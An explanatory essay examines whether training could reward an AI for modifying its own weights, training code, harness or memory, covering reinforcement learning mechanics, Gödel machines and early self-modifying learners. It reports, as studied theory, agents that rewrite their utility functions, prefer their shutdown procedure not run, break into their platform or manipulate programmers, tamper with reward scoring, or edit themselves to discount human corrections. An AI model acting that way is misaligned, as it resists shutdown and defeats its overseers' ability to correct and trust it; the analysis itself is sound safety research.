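# Whether training could reward an AI for modifying its own code

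## What counts as an AI's own code, and how training rewards an action

Self-modification is a change that an AI system makes to part of itself during a task and that persists after the task ends. It is known mostly because of a larger idea, recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself, the improved version is better at making improvements, and the process repeats. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, connect the appeal of that idea to I. J. Good, who suggested that people might have nothing left to invent once they had built a capable enough machine. Good wrote long before the systems that people now argue about existed. Most of these are language models, which are neural networks that produce text one small piece, or token, at a time.

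Sceptics doubt that an AI could be trained to modify itself, because they think it would have no reward signal for doing so, no data to learn from and no access to its own code.

One objection about the training signal is that training strengthens only what a system does, and the system never modifies its own code. A language model in training answers questions, writes programs and operates tools. Editing itself isn't among the actions it is allowed to try, so it never gets rewarded for doing so. A more technical objection is that the training algorithm adjusts the values in a fixed list of numbers, and it is hard to see how it could work on a system that keeps changing the list's structure.

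The complaint about data is that even if a system did edit itself, it would have no way to know whether the edit was any good. People have published an enormous amount of code, but very few records of an AI changing part of itself, with measurements of the effect.

It is unclear why developers would give an AI access to its own code, or what the AI would do with it. The blog post *Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea* (2026) puts the question this way: "In a world of LLMs, what does that mean?" (LLMs are large language models.) The reply printed below it, written by Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6, is that a programmer who opens a program sees names, logic and intentions, while a model that opened its own network would see hundreds of billions of numbers. Participants in online debates about deep learning have made a similar case for years. Earlier writers imagined a "seed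 AI" that would read its own source code, find the clumsy parts and rewrite them. But the inside of a modern network was found by a search process rather than designed, and it has no tidy modules. Each new version also needs a training run that costs between tens of millions and billions of dollars.

These are good objections, but they combine questions that can have different answers. Somebody might be able to reward self-modification even if developers' usual training never does. Developers could also forbid self-modification whether or not their usual training rewards it.

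### The parts of a system that could change

The best reply in those debates is that a trained network resembles a compiled program, and that its source code is the code that defines its architecture, gathers its data, trains it, and puts it to use, with its prompts, settings and connections to the outside world. People write all of that as text, which a language model can read.

For the question of training it helps to sort a present-day system into four parts.

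| Part | Who normally changes it | Readable? | When a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: the numbers in the network that training sets and that determine its outputs | The training process, which developers run | No. Anyone with the file can open it, but the numbers carry no labels | When someone loads the changed file |
| Training code: the programs that define the architecture, the data and the procedure for updating the weights | Engineers, often with AI coding tools | Yes | Only in a successor that developers train with it |
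| Harness: the program around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and runs it as an agent | Engineers and, in some research, the agent | Yes | At the next start of the agent |
| Stored memory and prompts | Developers, users and often the agent | Yes, mostly plain text | At the next call to the model that includes them |

The sceptic is right that the weights are awkward to read or write directly. Training begins from blocks of random numbers, and the essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* gives an example of a block measuring 4096 by 512 by 1024, or about two billion numbers. A network with 70 billion weights would need about 22 years to type out replacements at a hundred tokens a second, with one token per number. In practice, a system that changed its weights would do what engineers do, which is to write a short program or pick some data and let the computer alter the numbers.

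Weights can be improved without being read. Ordinary training does this all the time, and no one involved understands the weights. Claude's reply in *Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea* also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system that can express arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. But the theorems only limit proof, and an engineer who changes a setting and sees the test score rise may have improved the system without proving anything about it. Because the weights aren't readable, they can't be improved by inspection, but improvement by trial is still possible. Whether a model can do anything useful with direct access to its weights would have to be tested by experiment.

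Training code is readable, but editing it doesn't change the model that made the edit. Any improvement appears in a successor. *NeoHorse-1* (2026) describes a benchmark called AI4AI-Bench that tests whether agents can modify training algorithms so that later runs inherit the improvement. Whether a successor counts as the AI "itself" is partly a matter of definition, but the distinction matters for training. If model A edits the code and model B comes out better, A doesn't change unless somebody uses B's score to train A. Language models do write code at AI companies. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites Anthropic's report that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, though that figure doesn't separate training code from other code.

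An AI comes closest to literally rewriting its own code when it edits its harness. Chen and colleagues define the harness as everything around the model that turns it into an agent, and call it "externally inspectable and editable", by the agent as well as by people. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives an example in which a system revises a prompt, tests the revision on held-out coding tasks and keeps it, without changing the weights. This is self-modification because the revision persists into later tasks, whereas a model that rereads its draft and fixes a mistake has changed only the draft.

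Memory is the least clear case, because many agents already write notes for their own later use. By the definition above, those notes are self-modifications, though modest ones. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reserves "recursive" for cases where a kept change alters how the system produces the next improvement. An agent that accumulates notes under a fixed rule doesn't meet that condition.

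So the complaint about access depends heavily on which part the sceptic means. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, observed that any agent that is part of the environment it acts on, and can act in versatile enough ways, can in principle modify itself. An agent with a command line and write permission on the machine that holds its harness can do this, even if nobody meant to allow it. In the forum thread *We need to revisit AI rewriting its source code*, one participant says that learning already changes an agent and is more or less unavoidable, but that people could probably switch off deeper self-modification. That sounds right, and it means access depends on what developers choose to permit.

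### How training changes the weights

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the network predicts each next token in a huge body of text, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, including program code and, presumably, research papers about agents that edit themselves.

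Supervised fine-tuning applies the same arithmetic to a smaller set of chosen demonstrations. Stanford's *Policy Gradients* (2026), a set of course slides, writes the objective as minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the demonstrated action, $D$ is the collection of demonstrations, and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ assigns to that action. Someone else supplies $a$, so the model doesn't need to have ever produced it.

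In reinforcement learning the model produces the material itself. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) makes this the contrast with fine-tuning: every solution in the training data, right or wrong, comes from the model under training. The training program samples several outputs for one prompt and gives each a reward, a number that it uses to make similar outputs more or less likely. Then it raises the probability of the outputs that scored above average and lowers the probability of the others. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, boils the update down to

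$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make action $a$ more likely, and $\Psi$ measures how good the action was. The update makes the action more likely if $\Psi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. A common choice for $\Psi$ is the advantage, which can be as simple as an output's reward minus the average reward of the other outputs for the same prompt.

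Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem. Two pass the tests and earn a reward of 1, and six fail and earn 0. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other seven, so a passing attempt has an advantage of 1 − 1/7, or 6/7, and a failing one has 0 − 2/7, or −2/7. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

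### Why an action that never occurs cannot earn a reward

The sceptic is right that training can't reward an output the model didn't produce. The update adds up contributions only from outputs the model produced, so any other output contributes nothing, however large its reward would have been. Its probability may still change as the weights change for other reasons, but not because of the reward it would have earned.

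"Never" is strictly too strong, because a language model normally gives every possible output some probability above zero. But *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that many correct outputs are so improbable that a realistic number of samples will miss them. If an action has probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ tries is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a one-in-a-million action and eight tries, that is about 1 in 125,000. Over a million prompts with eight tries each, the action would turn up about eight times, and training would reinforce it only when it scored higher than the other tries at the same prompt.

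Programs that learned Go did find moves that nobody had shown them, but they had far fewer actions to choose from. A Go board has 361 points, so even random play soon tries them all. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could write 10<sup>500</sup> different 100-token edits. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) identifies this larger space of actions and the head start from pretraining as key differences from the older game-playing work. Pretraining makes sensible outputs likely enough to sample, but it also confines most of the search to outputs that were already likely.

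Wu and colleagues measured how far reinforcement learning confines a model to questions it could already solve. They gave models thousands of attempts at many of their test questions, before and after reinforcement learning, and counted the questions with at least one correct answer. After training, one model with 1.5 billion weights could still solve 2,388 questions, could solve 48 new ones, and could no longer solve 175. It still became much more reliable. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, an earlier version of the trained model got 96% right at the first attempt, against 12% for the untrained one, but with 2,048 attempts per puzzle both reached 100%. The researchers also trained a different model, with 7 billion weights, in two ways on the same dataset. Supervised fine-tuning did not reduce the number of questions the model could solve on any of six tests, while reinforcement learning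 reduced it on four.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports evidence on the other side. It followed 3,795 problems that a model had failed in all of its first eight tries, and the model solved about 65% of them at some point later in training.

An AI that fails a problem eight times in a row may still be able to solve it, and training on some problems can make it more likely to solve others.

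The most useful experiment for the sceptic's question planted a behaviour on purpose. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to hit a target. Both models started out poor at it. After identical reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before that training, Qwen already had habits such as checking its work and backing out of dead ends, which Llama mostly lacked. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on worked examples that showed those habits and repeated the reinforcement learning, and Llama caught up. Examples with wrong final answers worked just as well, as long as they showed the habits. When Llama was instead fine-tuned on padding of the same length without the habits,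 it stayed at roughly 30 to 35%.

The experiment involved reasoning habits in small models and no code editing, but the same method could in principle work for self-edits. A self-edit is one proposed self-modification, which can be new code, new weight values, or data and settings for a further round of training. A developer can demonstrate self-edits or ask for them in the prompt, so that the model tries some and reinforcement learning can reward them. Self-editing doesn't have to be added as a separate action for an agent with a command line, because the agent can already use any command it can type. If self-edits never occur, that is a result of the particular training setup, which people can change.

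### What it means for a self-edit to help

The benefit of a self-edit $e$ is the expected score on held-out tasks after the edit minus the expected score before it:

$$B(e) = \mathbb{E}[\text{score after } e] - \mathbb{E}[\text{score before } e]$$

Held-out tasks are test tasks that nobody could consult while making the change. Without them, an edit that only stores the answers to the practice problems would look like an improvement. Something also has to produce the score, and Chen and colleagues define self-improvement so that "better" always means better according to some evaluator.

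The expectation signs matter because scores are noisy. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 independent tasks, its score will typically vary by about five points from one run to the next, so a rise from 50 to 56 after an edit could easily be luck. Choosing the best of many edits makes this worse. If a developer tests twenty useless edits on that agent, the highest score will be about 59 on average, and reporting that score would show a nine-point gain when the agent hasn't improved. The test used to choose edits therefore can't also serve as the final measurement.

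The definition also leaves out the resources used to find the edit, which belong to a separate break-even calculation. Including them can change the conclusion. *Dalek* (2026) cites a comparison with equal budgets for feedback and computation, in which automatic changes to the harness did not consistently beat using more computation on each problem.

Data can show the benefit of a code change only if it records both the change and its measured effect. A code repository has the changes and a leaderboard has the scores, but neither alone shows how much a particular edit helped. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a record that combines them. Each entry starts with a suspected cause of failure, such as the agent stopping before it finishes the work. For each cause, the system stores every change to the harness it tried, the reason for the change,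 a prediction, made before the test, of which tasks it would fix, and the test result. The held-out evaluation stays outside the loop. The sceptic may well be right that such data was scarce at first, but each tested edit adds to it.

### Rewarding the edit or rewarding its result

A developer could reward a system for the act of editing its own code, say with one point whenever it changes a file in its harness. The system would learn to change files, but this reward would not favor useful changes over useless ones. The developer could instead reward a result, such as the share of tests that pass, so that self-edits become more common only if they help produce that result.

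Ordinary reinforcement learning already rewards results, so it could reinforce self-edits by accident. Lambert explains that some algorithms give every token in an output the same advantage. If an agent adjusts its own harness halfway through a task and then does well, the update makes everything in the attempt more likely, including the adjustment, whether or not it helped. Over many samples, the effects of useless adjustments should roughly cancel out, and helpful adjustments should become more likely. Credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier action caused a later gain or loss, gets harder here the later the gain arrives. If training scores each task separately and restores the original files in between, it counts the ten minutes an edit takes now but not the hour it would save next week.

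To reward the later gain, somebody has to build an outer loop, a process that applies the self-edit, tests the changed system, and uses the result to train or select whatever proposes edits. This also answers the technical worry about an algorithm that must adjust a list of numbers while the list changes shape, because the model that proposes edits keeps its shape and the edited copy is only tested. But testing can be slow. An edit to a prompt may need a few minutes of trial tasks, whereas an edit to training code needs a training run before there is anything to score.

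## Theory: the conditions under which self-modification pays

Suppose an agent works through a series of tasks and loses one point of reward for every step it takes. It can use 50 steps to edit itself, for example by adding a script to its harness for a job it otherwise does by hand, and the script then saves 2 steps on every later task. The edit breaks even after 25 tasks. If the training process resets the agent after 10 tasks, the script saves only 20 steps, so attempts that include the edit score 30 points lower than attempts that don't, and training discourages it. Over 100 tasks, attempts with the edit score 150 points higher, and training reinforces it.

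An edit that costs $c$ steps and saves $s$ steps on each of $N$ later tasks changes the total reward by

$$sN - c$$

Only $N$ differs between the two cases. It depends on whether the edit persists between tasks and on the horizon, meaning how far ahead training counts rewards. Developers set both. They usually restore the original files after each episode, which is one attempt from the starting state to the final reward. When an episode is a single task, $N$ is zero, so this practice removes the reward for any edit that only helps with later tasks. Longer episodes with many tasks would restore some of that reward.

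Many reinforcement learning methods also discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 for each unit of delay. If each task counts as one unit, the discounted savings from the edit can never exceed $s/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.95$ that limit is 40 steps, so the 50-step edit isn't worthwhile even if the agent runs forever. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the limit is 200 steps.

Edits can also fail. If only one in five works, the average saving falls to 0.4 steps per task and the break-even point rises to 125 tasks. Over 100 tasks, training would still reinforce the edits that worked, but attempts that include an edit would lose 10 points on average. The model would have to learn which edits are likely to work before editing became worthwhile overall.

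### A machine that rewrites itself only after a proof

An agent could avoid bad edits by proving in advance that an edit will pay. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked out a design for a program that does this. A Gödel machine has a single life with no resets, and its goal at time $t$ is to maximise the reward $r$ it can expect from then until its life ends at time $T$:

$$u = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

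The machine starts with a problem solver, which can be any standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. It also holds axioms that describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, what resources each instruction uses, how rewards arise, what the designer knows about the environment, and the machine's own starting code.

The proof searcher tries out small programs that build proofs line by line. A program can add a line only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what the memory currently contains, so it can't insert a theorem that doesn't follow. It can also write down a candidate rewrite of the machine's software. The search continues until some proof ends in a theorem of this form:

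$$u(\text{run the rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the current code})$$

The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

If the machine keeps its current code, it also keeps searching for rewrites, so it can prove the theorem only if switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. Schmidhuber therefore calls such a rewrite globally optimal, although this optimality is relative to the axioms, the available resources and the machine's initial proof searcher.

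The break-even calculation is already part of the condition, because the utility function accounts for the resources used by every action, including the search for proofs. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. If making the change takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, it may be easy to prove that the change is worthwhile without calculating the exact gain.

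A system could have a reason to modify itself without any special reward for doing so, as long as its ordinary reward covers a long enough future. The Gödel machine does this without being trained to. It rewrites itself when it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected reward, so nobody has to reinforce self-modification.

The proofs can be very hard to find. In the simplest version of the search, the machine gives each proof-building program a share of its time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If there are 10 possible instructions and the right program is 30 instructions long, the search can take about 10<sup>30</sup> times as long as running that program directly. Even if the program needed only one step, a computer doing a billion steps per second would take more than 2,000 times the age of the universe to find it. The machine could switch to a better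 searcher, but it would first have to use the slow one to prove that the switch is worthwhile. A designer could help by starting it with a better guess about which programs to try.

The axioms look like an even bigger obstacle for present-day AI. To prove that a new prompt will help a language model fix more bugs, the machine would need axioms that let it derive how the model would respond to the prompt, and nobody knows how to write these. Schmidhuber acknowledges that a realistic machine can't benefit from improvements whose usefulness it can't prove within its limits of time and memory. In his simple example of a short proof, a machine that earns reward by pressing a lever proves that it should abandon a long set-up phase and start pressing. Later systems that rewrite their own programs test their changes instead of proving that they will help.

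A limited agent also can't work out what it would do with more computing power, because it would need that power to do the calculation. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) proposes that the agent learn the answer from experience. The agent would record how much utility followed each of its past actions and fit a model that predicts such values, which it could use to estimate the gain from an upgrade. Hibbard compares this to chess programs, whose playing strength rises in a roughly predictable way with the number of moves they look ahead, so a designer can estimate the strength of a deeper-searching program before building it. Hibbard also expects the agent to learn from improvements it observes in other agents, which would ease the shortage of data about its own edits. The paper doesn't test any of this by experiment.

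### Agents that can change their own goals

An agent with access to its own code might edit its goals rather than its skills. Everitt and colleagues modeled this case mathematically. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the world and its next utility function, the rule that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to what has happened so far. In a variant, it instead chooses its next policy, the rule that selects its actions. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here, because a single policy can already specify how the agent should respond to everything it learns.

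Everitt and colleagues use the running example of a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for winning. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it types the command depends on how it calculates the value of its options, and they compare three ways of doing this.

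| Agent | Utility function used to score the future | Policy assumed for later moves | Response to the command | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Either the current or the new one | Types it | Cares only about staying in operation |
| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | The current one | The one it will have by then | Doesn't type it | Resists correction by its designers |

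The hedonistic agent evaluates the future with its new utility function, so every later step has a utility of 1 and the discounted total is $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that total is 10. If the agent expected an average utility of 0.5 per step from playing chess honestly, it would get only 5 without modifying itself.

The realistic agent evaluates the future with its current utility function, under which only good chess has value. It predicts that a version of itself with a constant utility of 1 would have no reason to choose good moves and would win fewer games, so it rates typing the command lower than not typing it. The ignorant agent also uses its current utility function, but it assumes that its current policy will choose all later moves whether or not it types the command. It therefore rates both options equally and may type the command.

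The guarantee for realistic agents requires an agent that starts with an optimal policy and knows exactly what each modification would do. Its utility function can't reward or penalize self-modification, and its predictions about the world can't depend on which modifications it has made. Under these conditions, every policy the agent later adopts is also optimal by the original utility function in the situations that actually arise. Everitt and colleagues prove nothing about how such a policy would act in situations the agent never reaches.

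Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed that an agent that modifies itself only if it strictly gains by doing so would keep its utility function. Everitt and colleagues later dropped that restriction. Their realistic agent makes only harmless changes, even if it breaks ties arbitrarily.

The most important assumption for whether self-improvement helps an agent is that its starting policy is optimal. An agent that already chooses the best action instantly has nothing to gain from becoming smarter or faster. The 50-step edit helps only because the agent is slow. So the theorem shows that a perfect planner of the right kind wouldn't ruin its own goals, but not that a limited agent would leave its code alone. Everitt and colleagues mention faster computation as a possible benefit of self-modification and a reason not to punish all of it.

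Realistic agents also have reasons to make some changes their designers wouldn't want. If the designers intended the agent's utility function to change as it learned more about what people value, the agent might remove its ability to learn, because it judges future outcomes by its current function. If they made it try random actions to explore, it might remove that behavior, because exploring usually lowers its expected utility.

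Everitt and colleagues warn that agents built to maximise reward at each step, as in reinforcement learning, have the hedonistic incentive. The warning doesn't apply directly to language model training, because the training program calculates the reward outside the model. A command that changed a function inside the agent would bring no extra reward unless it also raised the number the program records. An agent could raise that number by tampering with the scoring program, which would be reward hacking. Everitt and colleagues treat interference with incoming rewards as a separate problem, and their guarantee for realistic agents doesn't rule it out.

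Their model builds on two papers about agents based on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), Orseau and Ring used an offer called the Simpleton Gambit to discuss whether various agents would modify themselves to their own detriment. In a companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau let the environment overwrite the agent's code. The reward-maximising agent then behaved like one whose only task was to survive.

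### Whether a capable planner needs any reward for it

All of these agents act on a calculation about the future, not on a habit reinforced by training. This suggests a different answer to the sceptic, which is that perhaps nobody needs to reward self-modification because a good enough planner would see its use. Omohundro (2008) made the best-known version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. A system that pursues a goal looks ahead and picks the actions most likely to achieve it. Changing its own software is one kind of action, and some changes would make it more effective from then on. Omohundro points out that such changes can bring huge benefits "because they last forever", which assumes a very large $N$ in the break-even calculation.

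Omohundro uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. He doubts that simple countermeasures would work. If designers made a system averse to editing its own machine code, it could still build an improved copy of itself or write an external assistant that used a better algorithm.

Arbital's *Convergent strategies of self-modification*, an encyclopedia-style page on AI alignment, gives a similar argument with a narrower condition. An agent acquires subgoals about its code by default if it chooses actions for their consequences and understands that it has code that affects whether it reaches its goals. For example, an agent that wants to make paperclips and finds a shutdown procedure in its code would prefer the procedure not to run, because the agent would make fewer paperclips after being shut down. An agent that couldn't reach its code directly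 might break into the platform it runs on, use a robot to operate a programming console, or manipulate its programmers into making the change.

A system with no such understanding could still drift towards self-modification. Arbital observes that if an internal property of a system affects its performance, optimising the result can also optimise that property, even if the system has no model of the connection. This is much closer to what ordinary training does. It works only if the internal change persists long enough to affect the reward.

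The planning argument explains how self-modification could appear without any training on it. A model that learned to fix other people's software could apply the same skill to its own harness, much as it might install a tool that nobody rewarded it for installing. But the argument assumes a system that plans and cares about results far enough ahead. If a model pursues only the reward for the current episode, and the files are restored afterwards, good planning would lead it to skip the 50-step edit.

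A planner with a long horizon might also decline to modify itself, because the changed system might not share its goals. Some people worry that they won't be able to give a powerful AI the right goals, and an AI that builds a stronger version of itself has the same problem.

An AI that copies its goal into a successor may still end up with a successor that works against it. If the AI's goal is to maximize the number of paperclips it makes itself, a successor with the same goal will value only the paperclips the successor makes. The two would then compete for steel, and the successor would be better at getting it. A trained network may also have picked up goals that differ from the ones its developers trained it on. It can't copy these from a file, so it would have to find them among billions of unlabelled weights. An AI that understood these problems might refuse to improve itself until it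 had solved them. It would probably understand them before it could solve them, since most people can follow the argument but very few can do machine learning research.

Omohundro accepts part of this, and writes that many modifications would be bad from the system's own point of view. The disagreement is about how many useful changes are safe. A faster processor, a new search tool or a script that saves two steps per task seems unlikely to alter what a system is trying to do. The system could also make small changes, test each one and keep a backup, although a version whose goals had changed would have no reason to restore the backup.

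So the reply is strongest for large changes, such as retraining the weights or building a successor, and seems weak for ordinary edits to a harness. It also depends on the system noticing the risk, so an AI that was good at machine learning research but didn't understand its own goals would go ahead with the change.

### Edits that help now and damage later learning

Training with a short horizon, which measures only current performance, would also reinforce an edit that improves performance on current tasks but makes the system worse at learning from future data. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) proved a result about when this can happen.

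The theory relies on capacity, a standard notion from learning theory. A learner uses a limited sample of examples to choose one rule from a family of possible rules, with the aim that the rule also works on new examples. The family's capacity is roughly its ability to fit anything at all. The usual measure, called the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible combination.

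Suppose a learner sorts numbers into "yes" and "no" by choosing one interval and answering "yes" inside it. It can produce all four combinations of answers for any two numbers, but it can't answer "yes, no, yes" for three numbers in increasing order, so its VC dimension is 2. If the learner can edit itself to add another interval whenever that corrects a mistake on its examples, each extra interval raises the VC dimension by 2. With enough intervals it can fit any set of answers perfectly, even random ones, so a perfect fit no longer gives any reason to expect correct answers on new numbers.

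Wang and colleagues consider every family of rules that a self-modifying learner could reach through edits that its own utility function would approve. They prove that the learner keeps a guarantee of learning from a finite sample, whatever the source of the data, if and only if a single finite limit covers the capacity of all those families. Without such a limit, a series of edits that each look like an improvement can make a learnable task unlearnable, and changing the training algorithm can't restore the guarantee.

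Wang and colleagues' proof that learning breaks down assumes a utility function that never decreases when the fit to current data improves and that gives a direct bonus for more capacity. With that bonus, an agent that has a supply of edits that add capacity while fitting the current data will unsurprisingly keep expanding. They reply that the bonus isn't essential to the boundary, because any policy that allows edits to increase capacity can cross it unless something enforces a cap.

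The cap is half of their proposed safeguard, a two-gate rule for accepting edits. At the validation gate, the system compares the old and new versions on examples that it didn't use for training, and the error rate $\hat R_V$ must fall by a set amount:

$$\hat R_V(\text{new}) \le \hat R_V(\text{old}) - (2\varepsilon_V + \tau)$$

$\varepsilon_V$ allows for possible differences between measured and true error. It appears twice because both versions have a measured error. The margin $\tau$ is the real improvement the rule requires. To pass the capacity gate, the new version must belong to a family that the designers fixed before looking at the validation examples, with capacity no greater than a limit $K$ that depends on the amount of training data.

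An edit that passes both gates lowers the true error by at least $\tau$ with high probability, which limits how many edits the system can accept. If the error starts at 40%, the best rule in the family has an error of 10%, and $\tau$ is 2 percentage points, the limit is 15 edits. The designers can reuse the same validation examples many times because $\varepsilon_V$ is large enough to cover every rule in the family at once. Even if the system tests many useless edits, it is unlikely to keep one that scored well by luck.

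The price is a very demanding test. Leaving out a constant factor, $\varepsilon_V$ is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{K + \log(1/\delta)}{n_V}}$$

where $n_V$ is the number of validation examples and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. With a capacity limit of 100, a 5% chance of failure and 10,000 examples, an edit would have to cut the measured error by about 20 percentage points before the margin $\tau$ even comes in. A million examples would bring this down to 2 points. For a common type of neural network, the available bound on capacity grows slightly faster than the number of weights. By the same rough formula, a network with a million weights would need more than a billion validation examples just to get back to 20 points. Language models have billions of weights.

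In practice, Wang and colleagues suggest tracking a simple stand-in for capacity, such as the number of weights or the size of an agent's library of functions. The limit on capacity would grow with the square root of the amount of training data. This method is easy to apply, but for a large model it would be a rule of thumb without the proven guarantee.

Experience also suggests an obvious objection, since modern networks often do well on new data even though they have enough capacity to memorise their training data. Wang and colleagues answer that one oversized network may be fine, but that hundreds of edits, each adding capacity, build up a risk that this tendency can't offset. Their evidence is a small numerical experiment in which the learner without a cap ended with a test loss of 0.409, 17% higher than the 0.350 of the learner with one. That is meaningfully worse performance, but hardly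 a collapse in the ability to learn. The theorem is about guarantees that hold for every possible source of data, and a system can lose such a guarantee and still learn well from the data it actually meets.

In the follow-up position paper *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) apply the idea to correction by people. They imagine a learner that updates on both task rewards and human corrections, and gradually edits its update rule to give the corrections less weight. It keeps improving at its tasks, but the same amount of correction changes it less and less. Their small synthetic study shows that performance can stay almost the same while corrections lose their effect. Tests of current behaviour could miss this change, so they propose giving the edited system a batch of corrections and measuring how much it still learns from them.

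## Experiments with small learners that can change themselves

In the 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber's group built small programs that learned to change themselves usefully, with an ordinary reward as the only signal. The researchers included self-change among the actions the programs could take. *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Schraudolph, 1997) uses "policy" to mean all the parts of a learner that can change. A self-modifying policy also contains the procedure that changes it.

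### Instructions that alter later instructions

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a learner that writes a simple program as it runs. Its memory has a row of cells for instructions, and for each cell its policy holds a probability for each instruction that could go there. The main experiment uses seven instructions. Five handle addition, subtraction, multiplication, copying a number and jumping back to the first cell. The sixth, IncProb, raises one of the probabilities by 15% and scales down the others for the same cell. The seventh, EndSelfMod, switches IncProb off for a while so that the learner can collect some rewards before the next check.

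Only the IncProb instruction can change the policy, including the probability of choosing IncProb itself. At the start, all seven instructions are equally likely, so the learner modifies itself often and at random. No instruction's probability can fall below 0.001, so every instruction remains possible. The objection that training can't reward an action that never occurs therefore doesn't apply to this learner.

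Most random changes are useless or harmful, so the learner saves the old probabilities on a stack before each change and can restore them later. From time to time it applies a test called the success-story criterion. If $R(t)$ is the total reward up to the present time $t$, the newest surviving change dates from time $t_2$ and the one before it from $t_1$, then the newest change stays only if

$$\frac{R(t)-R(t_2)}{t-t_2} > \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1}$$

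The learner keeps its newest change only if it has earned reward faster since that change than since the previous one, with both rates measured up to now. Otherwise, it undoes the change and tests the one before it. For the oldest change, it compares the reward rate since that change with the average rate over its whole life.

In an invented example, a learner has earned 180 points in 10,000 steps. It made change A at step 4,000, when it had 40 points, and change B at step 8,000, when it had 140. Since B it has earned 40 points in 2,000 steps, or 20 per thousand steps. Since A it has earned 140 points in 6,000 steps, or about 23 per thousand. Because the rate since B is lower than the rate since A, the learner restores the probabilities it had before B. It then compares A's 23 with its lifetime average of 18 and keeps A. The learner undoes B even though its rate after B was above its lifetime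 average, because it had been earning 25 points per thousand steps between A and B.

If the learner had earned 200 points instead of 180, its rates per 1,000 steps would be 30 since B, about 27 since A and 20 over its whole life, and both changes would stay. But if it then earned only 20 points in the next 2,000 steps, the rate since B would drop to 20, below the 22.5 since A, and the next check would remove B.

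The clock never stops or resets, so the time the learner spends changing itself counts against the changes. The criterion measures what the break-even calculation predicts. It also credits an early change with rewards that came after later changes, which makes sense if the early change made the later ones possible. The weakness is that each change gets only one trial, so a useless change can survive if it happens to come just before a good one, and a good change can be undone after a run of bad luck. In practice the learner judges all the changes made between two checks as one batch, which makes this worse. Schmidhuber concedes in *Gödel Machines* that the method measures usefulness by experience and doesn't necessarily favour changes that are provably the best.

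### What the early learners achieved

A maze experiment shows how much the keep-or-undo rule, called the success-story criterion, contributes. The learner had to find programs that reached a growing set of goals, and a fixed learning rule raised the probability of instructions that had worked before. Schmidhuber and colleagues ran it with and without the criterion, each at its best learning rate. When experience carried over from one set of goals to the next, the learner needed 873,000 steps in total with the criterion and 1.82 million without it. At the end, 63 changes were still in force with the criterion and 996 without it.

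Some of this gain came from undoing changes that had helped at first. After the learner found the fifth goal, its probabilities favored that solution so strongly that the sixth became harder to find. When rewards became rare, the criterion removed some of the changes, and the search got faster. The maze learner didn't choose how to modify itself, though, because the learning rule was fixed.

The learner with the IncProb instruction chose its own modifications. It had to compute five functions of increasing difficulty, from $x+y$ up to $(x+y-z)^8$, and earned 1 point for each answer correct to within 0.0001. The researchers gradually moved it to harder functions as its reward rate improved. After about 100 million trials it could compute the last function almost perfectly, with a program that did two subtractions and squared the result three times. By then it had modified itself about 500,000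 times, and only about 200 of the changes were still in force.

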